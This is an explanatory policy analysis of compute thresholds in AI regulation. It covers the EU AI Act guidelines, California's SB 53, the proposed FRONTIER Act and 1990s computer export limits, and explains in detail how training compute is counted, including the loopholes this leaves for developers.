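These figures may differ from the number of models the law will cover. Some Chinese models above 10^25 may never reach the European market, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But Epoch AI's database leaves out many obscure models, and companies that modify somebody else's model may take on duties of their own. The historical data also end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reasoning models.

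The table gives a single-year figure for the relative threshold, which makes it look far narrower than it is. At 14 to 16 models a year, it would cover about 60 models over four years, not very far below the 81 forecast for 10^26. The two thresholds differ more in their trend, because a fixed threshold adds more models each year than the last, while the relative threshold adds about the same number every year. That stability partly reflects the forecast's assumption that developers will keep dividing computation between large and small models much as they did before 2024.

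Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improvements in algorithms make it hard to use compute to track a fixed level of capability. The European threshold of 10^25 was too low for that purpose, since about 30 public models were already above it in April 2025. Raising it to 10^26 would have left only two models and given the Commission some time before it had to raise it again. But under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, even 10^26 would probably be too low by the end of 2028.

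Picking out the top 10 or 20 models by training compute suits the EU AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It suits the FRONTIER Act less well, because that bill addresses catastrophic risk, and a model does not become safer when another developer trains a bigger one.

Suppose a relative threshold is set at one tenth of the largest training run to date. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a run a year later uses 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would then escape regulation, even though better algorithms might make it more capable than the previous year's largest model.

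A relative threshold is also harder to comply with, because developers often keep the size of their training runs secret. A regulator could publish a new figure each year so that companies could plan around it. It would still be safer to keep a fixed threshold for cheap duties, such as notification and basic testing, and use a relative one only for expensive duties.

### Export limits on fast computers

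The United States has tried to keep a computing threshold up to date before. In the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. It measured the computers' speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a unit like FLOP/s. From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in these countries, or faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers.

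The government left the civilian limit unchanged for more than three years, then raised it 27-fold over the next two and a half. It announced new levels of 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 and 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002.

Officials raised the limit because manufacturers were selling ever faster machines as ordinary business equipment. A 10,000 MTOPS machine could still do the same weapons-design calculations in 2002 as in 1996. Congress also required six months' notice before a new level took effect, so officials had to predict how fast ordinary computers would be by then. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay would create the same difficulty.

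In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, also criticised the controls because buyers could link many slower, unrestricted computers together to match the performance of a restricted one. Changing the MTOPS threshold could not solve that problem, and in 2006 the government switched to a different measure of performance.

AI legislators face both kinds of change. Better algorithms require a new threshold, as faster office computers did. Post-training and inference are more like the linked computers, because they make training compute a weaker guide to what a user can do. The case for raising the threshold is weaker for AI, though, because a duty to test a model is still useful when fifty companies can build one, whereas an export licence achieves little once foreign buyers can get an equivalent machine elsewhere.

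### The dispute over 10^25

The choice of threshold became a public dispute in October 2026, after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. The most prominent critic of the bill's compute figure was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May. He still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

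On 17 October, Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) includes the post and describes the draft as classifying models above 10^25 as frontier systems, which is further evidence that the bill uses the same compute figure as Anthropic's earlier framework.

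Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had published an essay calling for federal legislation. He objected that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that rules meant for advanced systems would then reach less capable ones, and that large laboratories might gain an advantage over small firms because they could more easily afford to comply.

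Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. At the early 2024 prices Clark gives, a run of that size cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. His objection would be strong if the compute threshold were the only criterion.

The size test in Anthropic's framework addresses most of Sacks's concern. A start-up with $40 million in AI revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the framework, because it would be far below both the $500 million threshold for AI revenue and the $1 billion threshold for research spending. The concern applies better to the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, which has no size test, although its compute threshold is ten times higher.

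The size test does not help every company behind the frontier. A company with $600 million in AI revenue might train its best model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of what the leading models use, and the framework would still apply to it in full. More companies will be in that position if the AI market keeps growing and the dollar amounts stay the same, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually". The reply also depends on the final bill keeping the size test.

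The cost of compliance depends on the duties imposed. Anthropic's draft would require evaluations by independent parties, whom the developer could pay. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, compliance would be cheaper than Sacks fears, but the checks would also be less useful.

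Amodei's essay proposed heavier duties, including outside evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to halt the development of models that are too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Such a delay would be costly for a company whose model is a hundred times smaller than the largest. The case for reserving duties for models trained with well over 10^25 FLOP gets stronger as the duties get heavier.

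### Capability tests

Legislators could instead regulate models by what they can do. The law would apply to any model that passed a test of its ability to plan a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon, whatever its training compute. This would cover small dangerous models and exempt large harmless ones, and nobody would have to adjust a compute threshold each time algorithms improved.

Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests track risk better than compute does, but they reject the tests as a first filter because they are harder to carry out and come too late. A regulator cannot use test results from a finished model to decide which developers should protect their weights during training. A law based only on tests would also have to say who must take them. If every developer had to, even a student with a small translation program would have to have it evaluated for biological weapons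 risks. If only some did, the law would need another filter to choose them, and compute is the obvious candidate.

Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. An evaluator who tests a model for ten minutes without tools may miss an ability that a criminal could find in a week with better equipment. Failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator also has some reason to prefer a quick test. Bullock's worry about unlicensed evaluators would be more serious if their results decided whether the law applied.

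One possible compromise is "effective compute", which multiplies the operations used in training by the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to a reference year. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations with methods four times as efficient as the reference would count as 1.2 × 10^26. This corrects for better algorithms, but Heim and Koessler consider it much harder to measure than plain training compute. Developers keep many of their methods secret, and published estimates of efficiency gains differ too much to settle a borderline case.

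Using compute to choose which models to test, as Heim and Koessler propose, is the most workable design for now. Its main weakness is that a dangerous model below the threshold might go untested, and the EU's power to designate such a model helps only if the Commission has reason to notice it. Where the threshold is 10^26, legislators could require a short set of standard tests for models between 10^25 and 10^26. The tests would cost little compared with a training run of $10 million or more, and the results would give regulators direct evidence about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

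## How the operations used in training are counted

Developers estimate the total number of operations in a training run rather than counting them one by one. They work either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models and lets providers choose either. The two methods usually give similar answers for an ordinary training run. Bigger disagreements arise over what to include in the total, such as computation used to produce training data or run failed experiments.

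### Estimating from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. During training, the computer first runs each token forward through the model to get a prediction. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

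C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and slightly below California's threshold of 10^26.

Training a small model can take more computation than training a large one if the small model processes more text. Among the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model processed 36 trillion tokens and the larger one 3.3 trillion. Repeated tokens count every time, so for another model in the examples, which went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, D (the number of tokens processed) is about 10 trillion.

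The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on very long texts for about 5% of its training. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula's result is about 6% too low.

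### Estimating from the hardware

The other method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, U is the share of that peak the chips achieve, and L is the training time in seconds. Chips never run at peak speed for long because they wait for data and for each other's results. According to Erben and colleagues, U is usually between 20% and 60% for language models.

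Suppose the developer in the example used 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Together they could perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and at 40% of peak they performed 1.6 × 10^19. The run lasted 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds, so the total is again about 9 × 10^25 operations. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer would calculate the operations for each period separately and add the results.

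Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But it gives one total for everything that ran on the same chips, so it is hard to use for a rule that counts some techniques and excludes others. It also can't measure computation on another company's hardware, for example when a developer pays for access to somebody else's model to produce training data.

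The two methods can give different totals when a training run fails and has to be restarted. Suppose the run fails on day 40 and the developer restarts it from weights saved on day 30. The chips then run for a total of 75 days, and the hardware method gives 1.04 × 10^26. The parameter-based formula still gives 9 × 10^25, because the finished model was trained on the same number of tokens. The Commission's guidelines do not cover this case. Their general principle is that providers should count computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which favours leaving out the ten lost days.

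Recomputation causes a similar problem. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, and the example's total to 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission allows providers to leave out the repeated operations, but those using the hardware method can do so only if U reflects how many tokens the chips process, not just how busy the chips are.

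Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. They would require developers to report both estimates, partly because a large gap may reveal misreporting, and would compare an average of the two with the threshold. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and an annex uses the harmonic mean, but the inconsistency has little effect. For estimates of 9 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^26, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 1.05 × 10^26.

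### Adding reinforcement learning

Suppose the developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to difficult problems, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on a selection. Writing an answer requires only forward passes, which use two operations per parameter per token, so generating 10^13 tokens takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on 10^12 of those tokens uses six operations per parameter per token and adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

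| Computation included | Total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and training on the selected answers | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| As above, plus generating the selected answers | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| As above, plus generating the discarded answers | 1.16 × 10^26 |

The model is the same in every row, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations applies to it only if the developer has to count the operations used to generate the answers it discarded.

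This problem hardly existed when legislators chose the current thresholds. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because developers would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually added little to the total. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, it took 14% as much computation as pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues put the post-training share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In the example, a rule that ignored reinforcement learning would leave out 22% of the full total.

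### What the rules tell developers to include

California's SB 53 requires a developer to count the computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications it makes. The statute does not say whether "computing for" reinforcement learning includes generating the model's answers as well as training on them. The phrase most naturally covers both, because without the answers there would be nothing to reinforce. On that reading, a developer that used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, not counting those that generated answers, could pass the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. Such a developer would have a reason to argue for the narrower reading.

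Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, whether computation counts depends on its purpose. The total includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves. Taken literally, a test of purpose could include a failed experiment that was meant to improve the model, and exclude training that only teaches the model to refuse criminal requests.

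The Commission's guidelines count computation by its effect on the model rather than its purpose. As a general rule, providers should include all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributed to changing its parameters. They therefore count refusal training but not failed experiments. This broad total applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps to show whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only computation that contributed directly to parameter updates. A small developer therefore does not have to work out how much computation it used to generate data unless its model might pose systemic risk.

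Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a much wider count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would include all the computation a developer uses on a project before the system is finished, except for free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society. They worry that developers could use each exclusion to hide computation.

| Computation | SB 53 | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
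|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Include | Include | Include | Include unless it only reduces risk |
| Generating private synthetic data | No express rule | Include, with discarded samples | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | Include |
| Failed experiments | No express rule | Exclude | Exclude | Include |
| Training a separate model whose outputs teach this one | No express rule | Exclude | Exclude | Include |

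### Inclusion by default and AlphaGo Zero

Erben and colleagues call their approach "inclusionary by-default". A developer counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The count is narrower than the name suggests, because much compute-intensive preparation meets neither condition.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned entirely by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through many possible continuations, and the developers used the results as training examples. Producing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99.8% of the computation.

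The search did not itself change the program's parameters, but its results depended on how well the program played at that moment, and they would have been much less useful for training a different program. Erben and colleagues therefore include the search. The EU's rules would not apply to AlphaGo Zero, because a program that only plays Go is not general-purpose, but language models now learn in a similar way. In the example above, the model being trained wrote the 10^13 tokens of answers, so by the same reasoning the operations used to write them count toward the total.

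The study then weakens this result by proposing, for convenience, that developers need not track techniques in detail if together they use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. Generating the answers takes about 17% of the 1.16 × 10^26 operations, so a developer with no other small items to leave out could omit it and report 9.6 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues consider 20% small because thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for a model at 3 × 10^26, but a developer close to a threshold could use the allowance to stay below it.

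### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. Its use can involve compute in three separate steps: training the model that writes the data, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Everyone counts the third step, and the dispute is mostly about the second.

Suppose a company has an older model with 10^12 parameters write 2 × 10^13 tokens of textbooks and exercises, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It keeps the best quarter and trains a new model on it. Under the guidelines, the new model's total includes the whole 4 × 10^25 FLOP. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the best 10 without generating the rest.

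Erben and colleagues would count none of the computation used to generate the synthetic textbooks. Any model could learn from the textbooks, so the study treats them like a dataset that people wrote. It also notes that the computation can be hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers for training models, drew on 17 different models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their computation. A developer that buys such data may not know how many samples the seller discarded. Erben and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, which makes their exclusion difficult to reconcile with the Act.

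The Commission's rule is better for data that a company makes for itself. The company has the records, and without the rule it could shift computation from training to data preparation and still get an equally capable model. A company that buys data will often have to estimate the computation used to produce it. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could base this estimate on the price they paid and the market cost of computing.

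The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. This creates a loophole, because the company in the example could put its textbooks online before training and subtract 4 × 10^25 operations from its total. Casper and colleagues propose that a developer should still count resources it released itself shortly before starting the new model, for example within the previous six months. The Commission could adopt this in its next revision without changing how it treats public data released by others.

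### Failed runs, experiments and tests

Before a large training run, developers test ideas on smaller models. Suppose a company runs 50 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each and then trains its main model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines give a total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, because they exclude experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. Casper and colleagues' approach would include the experiments, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although they accept that it is sometimes unclear which model a piece of basic research belongs to.

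Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission on this point and compare such experiments to published research, which improves later models without being part of them. Counting the experiments also risks double counting. If a company runs 50 experiments totalling 5 × 10^25 operations and they inform three later models, adding them in full to each model would count 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

If experiments are excluded, a developer could describe useful work as a failure. The guidelines limit this by counting computation if the weights it produced become part of the final model. They treat computation used to generate private data in the same way. If the developer abandons a batch of generated text altogether, it is a failed experiment and the computation used to generate it does not count, but if the developer trains on even a tenth of the batch, all of that computation counts. A regulator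 would need records showing what happened to each large batch. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that gives the purpose of each activity, the calculation and the reasons for any exclusion.

Testing is less controversial. The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Counting it would give a developer just below the threshold a reason to test less. Casper and colleagues would also exempt training that only makes a model safer, such as teaching it to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their aims, because safety training can also improve capabilities and the two are often hard to separate. Safety fine-tuning has usually used little compute, so an exemption would seldom change whether a model crosses a threshold, and the disputes it caused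 would probably outweigh its benefits.

### Auxiliary models and distillation

Developers often use other models to train the main one, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes the compute used to train these auxiliary models, but the exclusion does not explicitly cover the compute used to run them. Under the general rule, providers should probably count the forward passes that produced the scores if those scores helped improve the main model.

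Erben and colleagues count the operations used in one stage of training the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B. In that stage, the developers collected answers from several models, had another model rate them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better answer in each pair. The count excludes the prompts, answers and ratings because other developers could reuse them. It includes calculating how likely an earlier version of Tülu was to give each answer, because those figures are useless to other developers. The included steps came to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the model. This stage raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, so even a perfect count gives little information about which stages of training improved a model.

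In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps it for internal use. It then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to generate answers with the teacher and train a student on them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, however much of its ability comes from the teacher. Under California's law, the company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. But if California counted compute the same way, the company could release the student without the transparency report required for frontier models.

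Casper and colleagues regard leaving out the compute used to train teacher models as the most important loophole. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model used to help train it. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version of July 2025 excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Including it would also cause problems, because a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would push every student above the threshold, even a tiny one that runs on a phone. A legislator could instead require developers to disclose the teacher and its training compute without adding that figure to the student's total.

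### Mixture-of-experts and merged models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active for a given token, because the hardware does no arithmetic with the others. If the model in the first example had 10^12 parameters but used only 10^11 at a time, training it on the same 1.5 × 10^13 tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the total of a trillion parameters might suggest a much larger run.

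Developers can also combine separately trained models, for example by averaging their weights to produce a single new set. The Commission requires providers to add up the computation behind all the weights they combine. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, makes two copies, trains one further on medicine and the other on law with 1.5 × 10^25 operations each, and averages their weights. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, for a total of 9 × 10^25. Counting it twice would give 1.5 × 10^26, more than the company used. The guidelines do not expressly address a shared base, but nothing in them calls for counting the same operations twice.

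The two approaches differ when a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. If it combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule gives a total of at least 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because they doubt that the combined model can do much that its parts cannot. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents this but may overstate the combined model's capabilities.

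Neither approach adds together the training compute of models that remain separate. If a service sends each question to the more suitable of two models, and each took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, both stay below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Merging the two into one set of weights would produce a model with a total of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Separate rules determine what each company must count when one builds on a model that another trained.

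### Numerical precision and integers

Computers can store a model's numbers with more or fewer digits. Many developers train with 16-bit numbers, and some now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let a chip work about twice as fast. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 32-bit and 16-bit precision.

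In the hardware method, the developer must use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. If the 40,000 chips in the example ran at 8-bit precision, their peak speed might be 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^15. At 40% of that peak, 65 days of training would total 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that used the 16-bit speed from the data sheet would report half the true figure and appear below California's threshold.

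Extremely low precision is harder to account for. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each weight in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce the example's total from 9 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^24. But they derive this figure from the energy the operations use, and the same study recommends counting operations equally at any precision. A developer should get a lower total for performing fewer operations, but not for using less energy on each one.

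The EU AI Act measures its threshold in floating-point operations, so a provider that trained entirely with integers could argue that its total was zero. Under the guidelines, providers are told to ignore differences in floating-point precision, but that does not fully settle whether integer operations count. Heim and Koessler use the neutral word "operations" because training now relies mostly on floating-point arithmetic but may not always do so. SB 53 already counts both integer and floating-point operations, and the EU could remove the doubt by adopting similar wording.

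### The accepted margin of error

The Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must also record their assumptions, method and the remaining uncertainty. The 30% margin is wide because providers often have to make the estimate before training is complete.

The margin is narrower than the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. If a provider's hardware estimate is 1.4 times its parameter estimate, it needs a reason to believe the lower figure before reporting it, and can't just assume that the margin will cover the difference. The margin allows only for imprecise measurement, so a provider can't use it to omit something that the guidelines require it to include.

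Near a threshold, a 30% error in the estimate can determine whether the law applies. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. To be confident of staying below 10^25 despite such an error, it would need an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24. SB 53's definition of a frontier model includes no margin. A developer in California with an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 and a 30% uncertainty could have used between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26, and would be wise to comply as if it had crossed the threshold.

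## When a modified model counts as a new one

A law that applies a compute threshold to models needs a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, releases it and later trains it with another 6 × 10^25. If the later training creates a new model whose count starts from zero, the developer never reaches California's threshold of 10^26, even though 1.2 × 10^26 operations went into the weights. It would be just as odd to attribute every operation to whoever last changed the weights, because a company that makes dental booking software could then spend $200 adapting a very large open-weight model and take on the duties of a frontier laboratory.

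Developers now update their models so often that Erben and colleagues find it increasingly hard to tell new models from modified versions of old ones.

### The one-third rule in the EU

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, acknowledges that developers may fine-tune models "into new models". But as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Act does not explain what kind of modification creates a new model or who is then responsible.

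Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier, a company that changes a model somebody else built, becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, one third of that is 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the original compute, does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40%, does. The one-third test counts only the compute the modifier added, even though the totals for the two modified models, 3.5 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, are both well above the threshold for systemic risk.

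A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission. But because the original model in the second case has systemic risk, the company must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This is sensible, since nobody can assess the risks of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training separately from the model that received it.

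The one-third test applies only to downstream modifiers, according to Orrick. If the original provider, or a contractor working for it, added the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider would have to keep its documentation up to date but would not need to create a new set.

If a modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate the original model's training compute, it can use a fallback threshold, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the first threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and become a provider. Whether the same modification to the same model makes a company a provider can therefore depend on what the original developer has published.

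For ordinary models, the fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost only about $23,000 at the early 2024 price that Clark used. A small company could exceed it without thinking of itself as an AI developer. Such a company would have good reason to choose an original model whose developer discloses the training compute.

The Commission's draft of April 2025 used fixed figures throughout. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts the draft's limit for modifying a model with systemic risk at roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so both companies in the example would have become providers. The draft also covered anyone who modified a model without systemic risk and knew, or should have known, that the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

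The relative test in the final guidelines is more lenient toward companies that modify the largest models. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $63 million, and stay below the one-third threshold. That modification alone uses nine times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the test is only indicative, but the company would have little warning. A better rule would treat a company as a provider if its modification used more than one third of the original model's compute or more than a fixed amount, such as 10^25 FLOP.

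According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the guidelines appear to avoid expressly calling a significantly modified model a new one. The firm nonetheless concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model from 2 August 2025 onwards. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A company that made such a change in October 2025 would therefore have duties for its modification almost two years before the original provider had to comply.

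### Fine-tuning an open model under American law

California's SB 53 has no one-third rule and adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run. If a small firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22, the fine-tuned version is a frontier model because the total includes the original run.

The firm is probably not a frontier developer. Under the definition on Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm used one ten-thousandth of that amount. Someone could argue that the original run counts as the firm's own because the statute includes it in the model's total, but that reading would leave the phrase "the person has used" with almost no purpose. Even if a court accepted the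 argument, the firm would not have the duties reserved for large developers unless it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million a year.

This reading protects small firms, but it can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model trained with 1.1 × 10^26. Neither company has used 10^26 operations, so nobody owes a transparency report for the model. A company might try to create this result by dividing the training between two subsidiaries, because SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but does not expressly combine their computation.

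The federal FRONTIER Act closes this gap but could burden small firms. Its definition of a frontier developer, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, omits California's reference to what the person has used. It requires only that an entity trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and that quantity includes the original run. The second company in the example would probably be covered, but so might the firm that added 10^22 operations, and the bill's lowest tier has no revenue test to exempt it. Congress could solve both problems by counting all the computing power but covering only companies that contributed a substantial amount themselves when modifying a model.

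California's legislature had already tried something like this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, fine-tuning a model that was already covered would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Less fine-tuning would have produced a "covered model derivative", so the small firm would have had a clear answer. But fine-tuning would not have counted if the starting model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the model at 1.1 × 10^26 would have escaped this bill too.

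### "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act also has a test based on deployment rather than computation. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill gives three examples: letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature.

Suppose a developer offers a model through an API in January and publishes the weights in June without further training. A test based on compute would show no change, but the risk has changed a great deal because users can now remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. The FRONTIER Act would treat the June release as a substantial modification, which can require a new disclosure.

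The definition works less well in the opposite case. A developer might improve a model with 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and offer it through the same API, on the same terms and with the same features. The model could be much more dangerous, but it is debatable whether the developer has changed how it is deployed. The phrase about necessary assessments does not help much, because a developer may not know a new assessment is necessary until it has tested the model. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to set criteria for substantial modifications, which could expressly include large gains in capability.

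The same phrase causes a separate problem in the bill's definition of a frontier model, which counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any "other substantial modification". Releasing weights uses no training compute, so the defined meaning makes little sense there. SB 53 uses "material modifications" at the same point, but the FRONTIER Act reserves that term for changes to a developer's safety framework. The sponsors could avoid the confusion by replacing the phrase in the compute definition with "any other training that changes the model's weights".

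### Distillation and other ways to reuse a model

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to gain capability from existing models without a large new training run: extensive fine-tuning, using a trained model to train another, adding new parameters to a trained model, and running more computation for each answer. They suggest how rules could be drafted to address each.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
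|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 14.4% more training compute gives a detectable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about ten times less compute | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Adding parameters | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower a 10^26 threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 as a precaution |
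| More computation per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace a hundredfold increase in training | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

The 15% figure is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is merely called fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up successive rounds, so a developer could not avoid the limit by splitting the work up. They do not want to count all fine-tuning, partly because there is so much of it. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

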